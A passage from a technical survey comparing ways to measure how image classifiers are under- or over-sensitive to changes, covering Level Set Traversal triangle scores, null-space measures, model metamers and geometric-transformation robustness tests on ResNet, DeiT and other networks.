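| DeiT-S, adversarial | 0.046 | 0.821 | 0.898 | 0.219 |

The second table gives the confidence measures. The last four columns are triangle fractions for allowed drops of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

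| Model | Source | Path | Triangle | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| DeiT-S, standard | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DeiT-S, adversarial | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.76 |

### Five rankings of four models

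The measures rank the models in five different orders. In the next table, R and D are the standard ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, and R* and D* are their adversarially trained versions.

| Measure | Most to least under-sensitive |
|---|---|
| All four distances | R, D, R*, D* |
| Path confidence | R, D, R*, D* |
| Triangle confidence | R*, D, D*, R |
| Triangle fraction, drop of 0 | D, R*, D*, R |
| Triangle fraction, drop of 0.1 | R*, D, R, D* |
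| Triangle fraction, drop of 0.2 | R*, D, D*, R |
| Triangle fraction, drop of 0.3 | R*, D*, D, R |

The standard ResNet-50 is the most under-sensitive model when measured by distance, but the least when measured by triangle confidence. Random variation in which images were chosen is unlikely to explain this disagreement, because with about 1,000 source images, the standard error of each average triangle confidence is below 0.004. However, the paper tests only one trained network of each kind.

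In their slides, *Exploring Blind Spots of Vision Models*, Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained models are "significantly more under-sensitive". The triangle results for ResNet-50 support this and agree with the trade-off on altered digits. For DeiT-S, however, adversarial training lowered triangle confidence from 0.68 to 0.59 and raised the triangle fraction only for a drop of 0.3. In the paper, they call the trend less apparent for DeiT-S and attribute this to the adversarially trained version's low confidence on the source images.

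That difference in starting confidence affects every threshold. For a drop of 0.3, a mixture counts if confidence is at least about 0.69 for the standard ResNet-50, but only about 0.46 for the robust DeiT-S. Dividing average triangle confidence by average source confidence gives 0.94 for the robust ResNet-50, 0.80 for the standard DeiT-S, 0.78 for the robust DeiT-S and 0.57 for the standard ResNet-50. The order is the same as for raw triangle confidence, but the two DeiT-S models are now almost equal.

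The problem is worse on CIFAR-10, where Balasubramanian and colleagues compared a standard network with three adversarially trained ones. One of these three, by Wu and co-authors, had an average source confidence of only 0.629. It had the lowest triangle confidence of the four networks, at 0.785, but the highest triangle fraction for a drop of 0.1, at 99.7%. All three adversarially trained networks were more confident on the triangles than on the original photographs. This can happen because the search stops when confidence falls too far but not when it rises. The search therefore explores a superlevel set, although its name refers to level sets.

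### Long spikes and broad regions

Distance and triangle confidence disagree partly because distance measures how close a region comes to images of other classes, while triangle confidence measures how much of the space between those points the region fills.

A regular triangular grid of 66 points has 11 along each side, and 21 of the 66 lie on the two sides that start at the source. The standard ResNet-50's confidence averages 0.96 along those two sides and 0.56 over the whole grid, so it must average about 0.37 over the other 45 points. The same calculation gives an average of about 0.78 over those 45 points for the robust ResNet-50. The standard network's "goose" region therefore seems to have long, thin spikes that reach other photographs, while the robust network's region fills much more of the triangle.

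Balasubramanian and colleagues call this shape star-like because straight lines run from the source to each tip without leaving the region. Just beyond a tip, confidence drops rapidly. They suggest that such long, straight spikes can exist because many directions are available. A network with ReLU layers behaves linearly within each of many small pieces of the input space. A straight path that crosses n pieces has to be at right angles to about n gradients, which typically leaves 150,528 − n directions. For a path across 1,000 pieces, more than 149,000 directions would remain.

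The two measures also affect each other. Balasubramanian and colleagues varied the number of steps for the standard ResNet-50, using 500 images:

| Steps | RMSE to target | LPIPS to target | Triangle confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.141 | 0.288 | 0.91 |
| 200 | 0.052 | 0.064 | 0.70 |
| 300 | 0.019 | 0.011 | 0.61 |
| 400 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.56 |

If the search runs for fewer steps, the final images are closer to the source, so their triangle covers less of the space between classes. A model that slows the search can therefore get a high triangle confidence just because its final images have not reached their targets.

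This explains only part of the gap between the two ResNets. After 200 steps, the standard network's final images are about as far from their targets (LPIPS 0.064) as the robust network's are after 400 (0.057). At that distance, triangle confidence is 0.70 for the standard network and 0.83 for the robust one. This comparison narrows the gap from 0.27 to 0.13, but the robust ResNet-50 still appears more under-sensitive by this measure.

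The distance score for the standard ResNet-50 mostly reflects the search's settings. If nothing obstructed the search, each step would cover 1% of the remaining distance, leaving 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or 1.8%, of the starting distance after 400 steps. The RMSE values in the table fit this pattern closely and imply a starting distance of about 0.39. An unobstructed search would therefore end at about 0.007, and the measured value is 0.008. The network barely obstructed the search, so a longer search would probably have given a lower score.

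### Does the distance measure the other failure?

The final image in the goose search looks like the terrier photograph, but the model labels it "goose". The type of failure it shows depends on the reference image, and compared with the terrier it is a sensitivity-based adversarial example. The distance score then measures how small a change to the terrier photograph makes the model label it "goose", so a small distance indicates poor robustness in the ordinary sense. The ranking fits this interpretation, because both standard networks have smaller distances than both adversarially trained ones.

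The search also contains a small adversarial attack, because its correction moves the image in the direction that increases confidence in "goose", as an attacker would to make the model classify the terrier as a goose. After 400 steps, the standard ResNet-50's average LPIPS distance was 0.147 without the correction and 0.002 with a correction one-tenth the usual size. The final image therefore needs tiny adversarial changes to become almost identical to the target.

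Balasubramanian and colleagues reply that ordinary adversarial examples have no high-confidence straight path to the source image. They took 1,000 pairs of photographs and altered the first in each pair until a standard ResNet-50 gave it the label of the second, the source. They then measured the model's confidence in that label along the straight line between the altered photograph and the source. The median confidence was high at both ends but close to zero in between. For the images from Level Set Traversal, it stayed close to 1 along the whole line.

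This shows that the search finds something that ordinary attacks miss. A mixture of one-fifth goose and four-fifths final image would presumably look like a dog to most people, yet differ visibly from the terrier photograph. If the model confidently labels it "goose", the failure isn't just a reaction to faint noise. This evidence supports the path and triangle measures but not the distance score, because an ordinary adversarial example equally close to the terrier would get the same score. The comparison also covers only one of the four models.

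Each mixture contains the adversarial change in the same proportion as it contains the final image. A useful control would be to mix the goose with the unaltered terrier and compare where people's labels change with where the model's do. If the model still labelled the mixtures "goose" well after people had switched to "dog", the failure would not depend on the adversarial change.

Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, found the same ambiguity with a stricter criterion, matching a model's whole internal representation instead of its confidence in one class. They made invisible changes to a photograph until its representation nearly matched that of a very different photograph. The model is excessively sensitive when the altered image is compared with its original, and excessively invariant when it is compared with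 the second photograph.

### What if the path can bend?

The absence of a straight path doesn't prove that an adversarial example lies in a separate region. Fawzi and co-authors found in 2018 that nearly straight paths often connect two images with the same model label without leaving that label's region, as *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2026) recounts. A slightly bent path might therefore connect an ordinary adversarial example to the goose. The difference between that example and an image from Level Set Traversal would then come from the region's shape.

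Swaminathan and Akgün tested whether these regions also have holes. They drew a loop through four images that the model gave the same label and tried to fill it with a surface on which every sampled point kept that label. When a patch of the surface failed, they divided it into four smaller patches and moved any new corner points with the wrong label back into the region. They filled all 6,000 loops across six ImageNet classifiers. As a control, they ran the method on an artificial region with a known hole. The method failed to fill the loop around the hole, as it should, unless the hole was smaller than the method's resolution.

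A test for holes therefore didn't separate these six models. The models did differ in the share of loops that could be filled without subdivision, which was 6.5% for DenseNet-121, 15.9% for ResNet-50 and 41.5% for Swin-T, a vision transformer. But each model had its own set of images, and for two of the models, visiting the same four images in a different order changed whether subdivision was necessary in about one class in five. Swaminathan and Akgün warn that the amount of subdivision doesn't measure an intrinsic complexity of the regions. Triangle scores have a similar limitation because they also depend on which images form the corners. The loop results also don't show whether meaning changed, because the researchers chose images by the model's label and didn't ask people whether the content changed.

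### Following directions with no effect

In *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*, Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2024) explore inputs that produce the same values for all of a model's outputs, without choosing a target. At each step, they calculate the Jacobian J, a table of how strongly each input value affects each output. The eigenvalues of JᵀJ are the squares of J's singular values, so an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of zero is a direction that has no immediate effect on any output. They take a short step in one such direction, chosen at random, and repeat.

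The researchers tested the new method on a small vision transformer trained on MNIST, where 1,000 steps took 339 seconds on average. A trial-and-error method could produce up to 36,000 images in that time, but only 19 remained on average after the researchers removed those with almost no variation between pixels. All 1,000 images from the new method passed the same filter.

This search has two disadvantages for scoring excessive invariance. A random walk may not reach an image with a new meaning, so a tester would have to add a target, as in Level Set Traversal. The computation also grows with the cube of the number of input values, so going from 784 values to 150,528 would multiply it by about seven million, whereas Level Set Traversal needs only one gradient per step.

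### Null-space measures

The directions in that search can change from one image to the next. A null space, in contrast, contains changes that have no effect on any image. Li and Short (2024), in *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography*, extend the idea from linear maps to neural networks:

N(f) = { v : f(x + a·v) = f(x) for every image x and every number a }.

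Li and Short's digit classifier has a null space of 752 dimensions out of 784. They combined the null-space part of one digit image with a faint version of the non-null-space part of another. The result looked like the first digit, but the network confidently classified it as the second, so changes in the null space can change an image's meaning.

The number of dimensions is no better as a score for convolutional networks, which start by sliding small filters over the image. Li and Short calculate that one 3-by-3 filter applied without padding usually has a null space of 108 dimensions on an MNIST image. With six filters, a change must lie in all six null spaces to leave the layer's output unchanged, and probably only a change of zero does. Such a network would get a perfect score, even though convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 can be excessively invariant.

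*Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2024) shows that vision transformers have the same problem. A transformer first uses a linear map to convert each patch of the image into a list of numbers. A colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels contains 768 values. ViT-tiny reduces them to 192, so the null space for each patch has 576 dimensions, or 112,896 for a photograph of 196 patches. ViT-small has a null space of 384 dimensions per patch with 16-pixel patches and 2,688 with 32-pixel patches. ViT-large has a null space of 2,048 dimensions per patch with 32-pixel patches and none with 16-pixel patches.

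The later layers aren't linear, so Liu and colleagues look for an approximate null space there. They search for one noise pattern that, when added to the numbers from the first stage, changes the model's output by at most a small average amount across many images. The length of the largest such pattern depends on training, so it could be more informative about a model than the number of dimensions. Direction matters too, since shuffling the pattern's entries, which preserves its length, made the model's predictions much less stable.

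Liu and colleagues then trained the models to tolerate this noise. The length of the tolerated noise grew, and ViT-small's average score across accuracy and robustness tests rose from 26.5 to 34.5. They therefore treat a larger null space as an improvement, whereas Level Set Traversal treats a larger region as a sign of under-sensitivity. Both interpretations can be correct, because neither the number of dimensions nor the length of the noise distinguishes nuisance changes from semantic ones.

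## Can people tell which models ignore the wrong things?

Measuring how much a network ignores doesn't show whether people would ignore the same things. A more direct test is to make an image that the network represents almost exactly as it represents a photograph, then ask people what the new image shows. If the photograph shows an elephant and people see one in the new image too, the network has ignored only differences that don't matter for naming the object. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, ran this test on dozens of image and speech networks. Their results distinguish between some models that do equally well on other measures, but the scores also depend on how the tester makes the images.

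### Making a metamer

The search for a model metamer starts from random noise. At each step, it compares a chosen layer's activations for the current image with the same layer's activations for the photograph, and changes the pixels slightly to bring the two closer. The network's weights stay fixed. The search minimises

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

where A is the list of activations for the photograph and A′ the list for the current image. Feather and colleagues took 24,000 steps per image. The method works on any layer with usable gradients, so unlike metameric sampling it doesn't need a reversible network.

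Suppose a layer computes only the sum of two pixels. The photograph is (0.9, 0.1), with a sum of 1.0, and the starting noise is (0.5, 0.3), with a sum of 0.8. The search raises both pixels equally and stops at (0.6, 0.4), where the sum matches the photograph's. The difference between the pixels is still 0.2, as in the noise, while the photograph's is 0.8. Whatever the layer ignores stays as it was in the starting image, so a layer that ignores a lot leaves most of the noise in place.

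A metamer's activations never match the photograph's exactly, so Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if it passed two checks. Its activations had to resemble the photograph's much more closely than chance would explain. To judge this, they used three similarity measures and compared the results with those for a million random pairs of images. The network also had to give the metamer and the photograph the same label. When one layer matches, the later layers match too, but earlier ones usually don't.

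### What people recognised

Feather and colleagues started from 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 in each of 16 categories such as bear, clock and truck. Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and then clicked one of 16 icons. Each experiment had about 20 participants, and each person saw only one version of each photograph.

For all ten standard networks, people recognised metamers from early layers, which look much like the originals. Recognition fell from layer to layer and was close to chance (1 in 16) at the last layers, where many metamers look like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results. Training on images with altered textures makes a network rely more on shape, but networks trained this way also gave similar results, so a bias towards texture doesn't explain the failure.

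Every adversarially trained network had more recognisable metamers than its standard counterpart, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not help. People still recognised the adversarially trained networks' late-stage metamers less often than ordinary photographs.

An unrecognisable metamer, like Borji's colour noise, has lost its old label without gaining a new one, so it differs slightly from the failure that Tramèr and colleagues measured with altered digits. People's answers showed no reliable pattern at the late stages, so they were apparently not seeing some other object. A classifier could therefore agree with people about every recognisable picture and still do badly on this test.

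A model can also easily pass this test for the wrong reason. Feather and colleagues point out that a model that just copies its input would have perfectly recognisable metamers, because it ignores nothing, but it couldn't classify anything. A metamer score is therefore meaningful only alongside accuracy.

### Is this just robustness under another name?

Across 26 image networks, people's recognition of final-stage metamers had a correlation of 0.73 with adversarial robustness. Most of this correlation arose because the adversarially trained networks scored higher than the rest on both measures. To see whether the link held among adversarially trained networks alone, Feather and colleagues tested 25 of them from a robustness leaderboard and found a correlation of 0.31, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.099).

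With only 25 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6, so a moderate correlation is still possible. But even at 0.6, the two measures would rank many pairs of models in opposite orders.

Two variants of AlexNet, an early image classifier, give clearer evidence. LowpassAlexNet smooths its activations before downsampling them, which avoids false patterns from coarse sampling. VOneAlexNet begins with fixed filters modelled on the first visual area of the brain, with noise added during training. Both were more robust to adversarial perturbations than the standard AlexNet, by about the same amount. But people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers much more often than VOneAlexNet's (p < 0.0001), a difference that measuring robustness alone would have missed.

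Metamer recognition also had almost no correlation with robustness to unusual images such as silhouettes and blurred photographs (−0.16 and −0.17 on two benchmarks). It did not correlate significantly with how well the networks predicted activity in the visual cortex either.

Noisy answers don't explain these weak correlations. When Feather and colleagues split the participants into halves and compared the two sets of scores, the estimated reliability was between 0.92 and 0.97, depending on which layers they used. Some of that consistency again comes from the large gap between the two groups of networks, so the order of networks with similar scores may still be unreliable.

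### Layers, guesses and searches

LowpassAlexNet's metamers were more recognizable than the standard network's mainly at intermediate layers, and little more recognizable at the final stage, so the choice of layer affects how different two models appear. Networks with different architectures usually have no matching intermediate layers, and Feather and colleagues compared recognition layer by layer only between networks with the same architecture. All classifiers have a final stage, but people score close to chance on standard networks' metamers from that stage, which makes those networks hard to rank.

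Choosing from 16 icons raises the scores. Subtracting the 6% expected from guessing doesn't fully correct for this, because a badly distorted image can still contain a hint. A patch of blue might suggest an aeroplane, a bird or a boat, and someone who guesses among those three will be right about a third of the time without recognising anything. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that the task inflates performance.

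The search can also favour some networks. Changing its settings altered how the metamers looked, though people still couldn't recognise the late-stage ones from standard networks. The larger worry is that gradient descent may not sample a network's metamers evenly. Two networks could have equally many unrecognisable metamers, but if the search finds them more easily in one, that network will score worse. Feather and colleagues know of no reason to expect this, but see no obvious way to rule it out.

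Starting from noise doesn't steer the search towards any particular object, unlike the attack on the ResNet-152, which started from a second photograph. LowpassAlexNet and VOneAlexNet resisted that kind of attack about equally well, although their metamers differed greatly.

### An added term can make any model look bad

Earlier studies seemed to disagree about whether the late layers of ordinary networks retain anything people can recognise. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, trace the disagreement to what each study asked the search to minimise. They call images with nearly the same representation "identically represented inputs" and write the general form as

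loss = ‖g(x_t) − g(x)‖ / ‖g(x_t)‖ + λ · R(x).

Here x_t is the photograph, x the image under construction, g the network up to the chosen layer, and λ the weight of an added term R. The researchers compared three versions:

- **No added term:** R is 0, as in the main experiments of Feather and colleagues.
- **Human-leaning:** R favours natural-looking images, for example by penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. In the version that Nanda and colleagues report, the representation must also survive small rotations, rescalings and colour changes.
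- **Adversarial:** R is minus the LPIPS distance to the photograph, so the search looks for an image that the network cannot tell from the photograph but that looks as different as possible.

To measure recognition, the researchers showed people the finished image and asked whether it looked more like the photograph or the starting noise. A network whose metamers still look like noise scores near 0%, not 50%, because people choose the noise. Three people completed each survey of 100 images. Surveying people about every network and every version would have been expensive, so the researchers also used LPIPS to make the same choice automatically.

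The next table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images for which the photograph was the closer match. "Robust" networks were adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1, and the last column gives their accuracy under attack.

| Network | People, no term | LPIPS, no term | LPIPS, human-leaning | LPIPS, adversarial | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, robust | 99% | 83% | 86% | 1% | 53% |
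| ResNet18, robust | 96% | 63% | 79% | 0% | 51% |
| InceptionV3, robust | 82% | 23% | 65% | 3% | 51% |
| VGG16, robust | 39% | 0% | 41% | 1% | 48% |
| DenseNet121, standard | 10% | 0% | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet18, standard | 0% | 0% | 21% | 1% | 0% |
| InceptionV3, standard | 0% | 0% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG16, standard | 0% | 0% | 22% | 0% | 0% |

The human-leaning term keeps the four robust networks in the same order but makes the differences between them much smaller. It also raises the standard networks from 0% to more than 20%, although the networks haven't changed. Feather and colleagues found something similar when they added a smoothness term for a standard AlexNet. People recognised more of its metamers, though still fewer than those of an adversarially trained version. The smoothness term also made the activations harder to match, and at its strongest setting only 2 of 400 metamers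 from an early layer passed the checks.

With the adversarial term, nearly every network scores poorly. Among the 14 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks in the main comparison, the highest score was 14%, for a robust ResNet50 on ImageNet. When the search started from a different kind of noise, its score fell to 3.5%, the same as the standard ResNet50's.

These low scores are less certain than they look, because LPIPS both guided the search and scored the result. The search could have increased the LPIPS distance partly through changes that people would barely notice. The paper's example images look nothing like the photographs, but Nanda and colleagues surveyed people only about images made without an added term.

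They recommend leaving out such terms when comparing models. The adversarial version puts almost all scores near zero, much as the worst-case measure did on the number line, and the human-leaning version raises a network's score because of a preference that the tester supplied. This is sensible advice for a ranking, though the plain search isn't neutral either, because its results still depend on what gradient descent finds from a noisy start.

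### Which networks came out ahead

Without an added term, the robust VGG16 and DenseNet121 differ by 60 percentage points in people's answers but by less than five in robust accuracy. This supports the view that recognition is separate from robust accuracy, although the comparison uses only one trained network of each kind.

The order of the four robust CIFAR-10 networks is fairly stable. It stayed the same when people judged reconstructions of random noise patterns instead of photographs, a much harder task, and when the researchers trained the networks on CIFAR-100 with their usual changes to the training images. The scores themselves vary more. In three of the paper's tables, the automated score for the robust ResNet18 is 63%, 77% and 87%, and for InceptionV3 it is 23%, 24% and 54%.

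On ImageNet, people's choices barely distinguished the robust networks. They chose the photograph for 99.5% of ResNet50's images, 95.5% of VGG16's and 93.2% of ResNet18's. Scores so close to the maximum suggest that the task is too easy, since even an image with only a trace of the photograph looks more like it than noise does.

Nanda and colleagues therefore also asked people to match each image to one of three photographs. ResNet50 again came first. ResNet18 beat VGG16 when the three photographs were random, but lost to it when they were similar. In the choice between photograph and noise, LPIPS scored VGG16 slightly higher than ResNet50, but the scores varied between versions of LPIPS, with standard deviations above 20 points. LPIPS clearly separates robust networks from standard ones, but not robust ImageNet networks from each other.

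Scores also depended on the details of training, so knowing that a network had adversarial training is not enough to predict its score. Flipping, rotating and recolouring the training images raised the robust ResNet18's score on CIFAR-10 from 30% to 77%, but left DenseNet121 at 94%. Standard networks gained almost nothing, even from stronger changes to the images. An ImageNet ResNet50 trained at 4/255 with a form of adversarial training that takes less compute scored 0%, and one trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 scored 51%.

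### Can other networks stand in for people?

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Like people, the other networks mostly failed to recognise late-stage metamers from standard networks, but they recognised more of those from adversarially trained networks. Across 219 stages of the image networks, recognition by other networks correlated strongly with recognition by people. This suggests that many of the harmful invariances are specific to one network, and that adversarial training removes some of them.

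The correlation means other networks are useful for screening out bad models with little effort, but it is weaker evidence that they can rank good ones. The 219 stages include early layers, whose metamers almost all observers recognise, and late layers, whose metamers almost none recognise. The correlation could therefore be high even if people and networks disagreed about which of two models was better at the same stage.

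Different networks can also ignore the same changes. In the parallel experiments on speech, a standard network's metamers transferred better to other networks than those of the standard image network did. Feather and colleagues suggest this may be because all the speech networks had the same first stage, modelled on the inner ear.

Several members of Nanda's team introduced STIR in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) to compare directly what two networks ignore. The tester makes images that one network represents identically and measures how similarly the other represents them. The result can depend on which network the images are made for. If network P ignores colour and network Q ignores nothing, images that P represents identically may have very different representations in Q. Images that Q represents identically must be identical,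 so P represents them identically too.

Linear CKA, the usual way to compare two networks, scores how similarly they arrange a set of ordinary images. It gave a higher score than STIR for two standard ResNet18s that differed only in their random starting weights, so networks can arrange ordinary images similarly while ignoring different things. In a worst-case version of STIR, shared invariance fell close to zero even for two adversarially trained networks, and the researchers set that version aside as not useful for comparing models. STIR doesn't use human judgments, so two networks that make the same mistake will get a high score.

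Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, match one image to several networks in turn, taking ten steps for each network and repeating the cycle 4,000 times. An image that matches all the networks has to keep whatever information any one of them uses. Other networks recognised the late-stage images with 42% accuracy on average, whereas accuracy in earlier experiments was usually below 20%.

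Sets of convolutional networks produced recognisable late-stage metamers, while sets of robust vision transformers produced metamers that looked natural but that other networks often misclassified. Lukas and colleagues describe the convolutional networks' metamers as more human-like, but they tested this with other networks and image-quality formulas, not with human participants.

Ensemble metamers could serve as a baseline for judging a single model. If people recognise the ensemble's metamers but not those of one member, that member probably ignores something that the others use. Ensemble metamers can't score a model on their own, because matching several networks removes the individual peculiarities that a score should measure.

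Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to families of networks in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*. They fitted each of 80 image classifiers, from 15 architecture families, to predict brain scans of people looking at photographs. They then made 9,000 images that each nearly preserved the predictions of every model in one family, and tested how well each image preserved the predictions of the other families. The error was 0.087 within the family and 0.413 outside it, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the average difference between two unrelated photographs.

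Their main contribution to model comparison is to separate a family's ability to make images that work well for others from its ability to respond correctly to images that others make. In one participant's data, VGG was good at making images but poor at responding to them, while MobileNet was the reverse. Differences between families in these two abilities accounted for 91% of the asymmetry in the results, measured by squared size. The tests above average the results for a model's metamers over whichever judges are available. This measures only how well the model makes images, and the result depends on how well those judges respond to images from others.

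However, the families were not equally hard to satisfy. AlexNet's family contained one model and RegNet's contained 15, but every search had 800 steps, so some of the difference in roles may come from the number of constraints. Ono and colleagues also compared predicted brain responses rather than labels, and did not ask people what the images showed.

### Letting people steer the search

All these tests finish their search before anyone sees the image, whereas *MAME* (multidimensional adaptive metamer exploration; Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2025) uses people's answers to decide which image to make next. It starts from a photograph and changes it along a direction taken from a network's activations. A participant sees the original and the changed version, then one of them again, and says which it was. Two correct answers in a row make the next change smaller, and one error makes it larger.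 The procedure settles at the size of change that people detect about 71% of the time.

Eight participants each completed 1,350 trials over two days, which used directions from three layers of one adversarially trained ResNet50. Changes based on the first layer had to be larger, by four measures of image difference, for people to notice them than changes based on the two later layers. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network's early processing is less like human vision than its later processing.

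This result need not contradict the metamer experiments, in which early layers did best, because the two methods measure different things. In MAME, each change to an image is designed to alter the network's activations. If people don't notice the change, the network is reacting to something they cannot see, which is closer to excessive sensitivity than to excessive invariance. People in the MAME task also judge whether two images look the same, while those in Feather and colleagues' metamer experiments identified what an image showed.

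In the journal version, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) describe the usual metamer test as indirect, because the model determines which images people judge. They note that their method can use other kinds of feedback. A tester could therefore hold a classifier's output nearly fixed, move the image towards another class, and use people's labels to find the point where the meaning changes. That would measure excessive invariance more directly and waste fewer images. The search would have to be fast, because each new image must be ready within two or three seconds. Kamao and colleagues needed only 50 steps per image because they started from the photograph and made small changes.

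### Why robust models pass this test and fail on altered digits

Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable, but it made classifiers worse at detecting that a digit had changed into another digit. The first result agrees with *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019), which found that robust networks' representations are approximately invertible. A search can recover an image close to the original from its representation alone. This is why images with different human labels rarely have nearly equal logits in these networks.

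Tramèr and colleagues argue that this doesn't conflict with their own findings, because Engstrom and colleagues studied features, while Tramèr and colleagues studied decisions. Suppose a robust network gives an original 3 a logit of 9 for "3" and 1 for "5". After someone edits the digit into a 5, the logits are 5.2 and 4.8. The logits have changed a lot, so the network is clearly sensitive to the edit and the two images are not metamers. But the logit for "3" is still higher, so the network labels the edited image incorrectly.

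Adversarial training can force this wrong label, but it doesn't force the activations to stay the same. Tramèr and colleagues write that robustness to large perturbations "implies nothing about the model's feature layers". Experiments have found that robust networks have better metamers, but this doesn't follow from the definition of robustness.

The explanation fits both sets of results, but the experiments also used different images and budgets. The digit experiments had budgets of 0.3 or 0.4 per pixel, while the metamer experiments used photographs and networks with much smaller budgets, such as 4/255 or 8/255 per colour value. Tramèr and colleagues expect the problem to spread to photographs as robustness improves. They point to attempts to make CIFAR-10 models robust to changes of 32/255, a size other researchers had already used to turn images of one class into another.

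Testing the same networks on both tasks would show how far the two scores diverge. Until someone does that, the choice of score depends on what the network is for. A developer who needs correct labels should give more weight to the relabelled images, while one who plans to reuse a network's features for another task has more reason to look at its metamers.

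## How far do changes that should not matter move a model's output?

Tests that use relabelled digits or metamers require people to look at the altered images. Many testers avoid this step by changing only something that people should ignore, such as an object's angle, the lighting or the background. The original label still applies, so the testers only record how far the model's output moves.

Tests that change an image without changing its meaning measure excessive sensitivity, but we also need them to score excessive invariance. If a model's output moves only slightly when the meaning changes, the result is hard to interpret until we know how far the output moves when the meaning stays the same. On their own, these tests favour models that barely react to any change, such as a classifier that always returns "3".

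### The average over many changes

Fawzi and Frossard (2016), in *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*, start with a set of changes, such as rotations, and give each a probability, so that mild changes can count for more than severe ones. For an image x with correct label ℓ, they average the probability that the model gives to ℓ over the altered versions, and then average over images:

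μ(x) = E_θ [ p(ℓ | T_θ x) ],  ρ = E_x [ μ(x) ].

Here θ is one particular change and T_θ x is the image x after that change. MNIST classifiers were tested on images altered by random combinations of shifts, rotations, rescaling and shearing at three strengths. The table gives some of the results, with ρ in the last three columns.

| Network | Test error | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
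| One layer | 1.26% | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| One layer, dropout | 0.88% | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| One layer, shifted training images | 1.04% | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Two layers | 1.16% | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Two layers, dropout | 0.68% | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.37 |

Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, cut the test error by 30% or more but hardly changed ρ, so the network with the lowest test error was not the most robust. The range of changes also affected how the networks ranked. The plain two-layer network was slightly more robust than the one-layer network trained with shifted images under mild changes, but clearly less robust under severe ones.

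The score depends on accuracy and confidence as well as stability. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 before and after every change scores 0.6, although its output never moved.

Fawzi and Frossard also calculate how many images are enough to estimate ρ. An estimate from M ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²) images will be within t of the true ρ with probability 1 − δ. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% probability, 738 images are enough. They add that if every image gets the same distribution of changes, only the total number of altered versions has to reach this figure.

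The number of different images still matters, however many versions of each are tested. Suppose a model is always right about half of the images and always wrong about the other half, whatever the change. The true ρ is 0.5, but a tester with one image will measure 0 or 1, even with a million versions of it. On ImageNet, Fawzi and Frossard used 200 images with 100 versions each and found scores of 0.62 for VGG-CNN-S, 0.67 for GoogLeNet and 0.68 for both VGG-16 and VGG-19. With 200 images, the formula guarantees an error of at most about 0.10. The real error is probably smaller, but the top three scores are too close to rank those models.

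### The smallest change that flips the answer

An average can hide a rare but easy way to fool a model. Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, instead look for the smallest transformation that changes the label:

Δ(x) = min over τ of d(e, τ), subject to k(x) ≠ k(x_τ).

Here k(x) is the model's label for the image x, x_τ is the image after transformation τ, e is the transformation that leaves the image unchanged, and d measures how far τ is from e. The model's score is the average of Δ over many images.

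The ManiFool search computes which pixel change would lower the classifier's score for the current label fastest. It keeps only the part of that change that a rotation, shift or other permitted transformation can produce, transforms the image slightly in that direction, and repeats these steps until the label changes.

A tester who allows both rotations and shifts needs a common unit for degrees and pixels. Kanbak and colleagues let the transformation grow gradually, add up how far the image moves in pixel space along the way, and divide by the norm of the image's pixel values. This makes any two transformations comparable, but it still measures change in pixel values. A one-pixel shift therefore counts as a large change for a finely striped shirt and almost no change for a plain one, although people would ignore both shifts.

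ManiFool finds a transformation that changes the network's label, but it may not find the smallest one. On MNIST, the average distance it found for shifts was 1.68, compared with 1.54 for an older method that searches a grid of transformations. For shifts, rotations and rescaling together, ManiFool found 1.26 and the grid search found 1.25, but ManiFool took 3.1 seconds per image instead of 29.5. Such overestimates don't affect a ranking if they are equally large for every network, but nobody can check that on networks too big for the grid search.

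Kanbak and colleagues compared several ImageNet networks on 5,000 photographs. Within each family, deeper networks withstood larger transformations, but ResNet-18 did worse than the shallower VGG-16. They also measured the distance at which half of all random transformations change the label. The two scores correlated, but the rankings differed slightly, with ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 doing better than the VGG networks against random transformations.

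Training on the transformations that ManiFool found raised a CIFAR-10 network's score from 1.13 to 1.78, while training on random transformations of typical size raised it only to 1.55. The score can't show whether such a network has also become less responsive to changes in meaning, because it compares the model's label after a transformation only with its label before, not with people's labels.

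### Can a score leave accuracy out?

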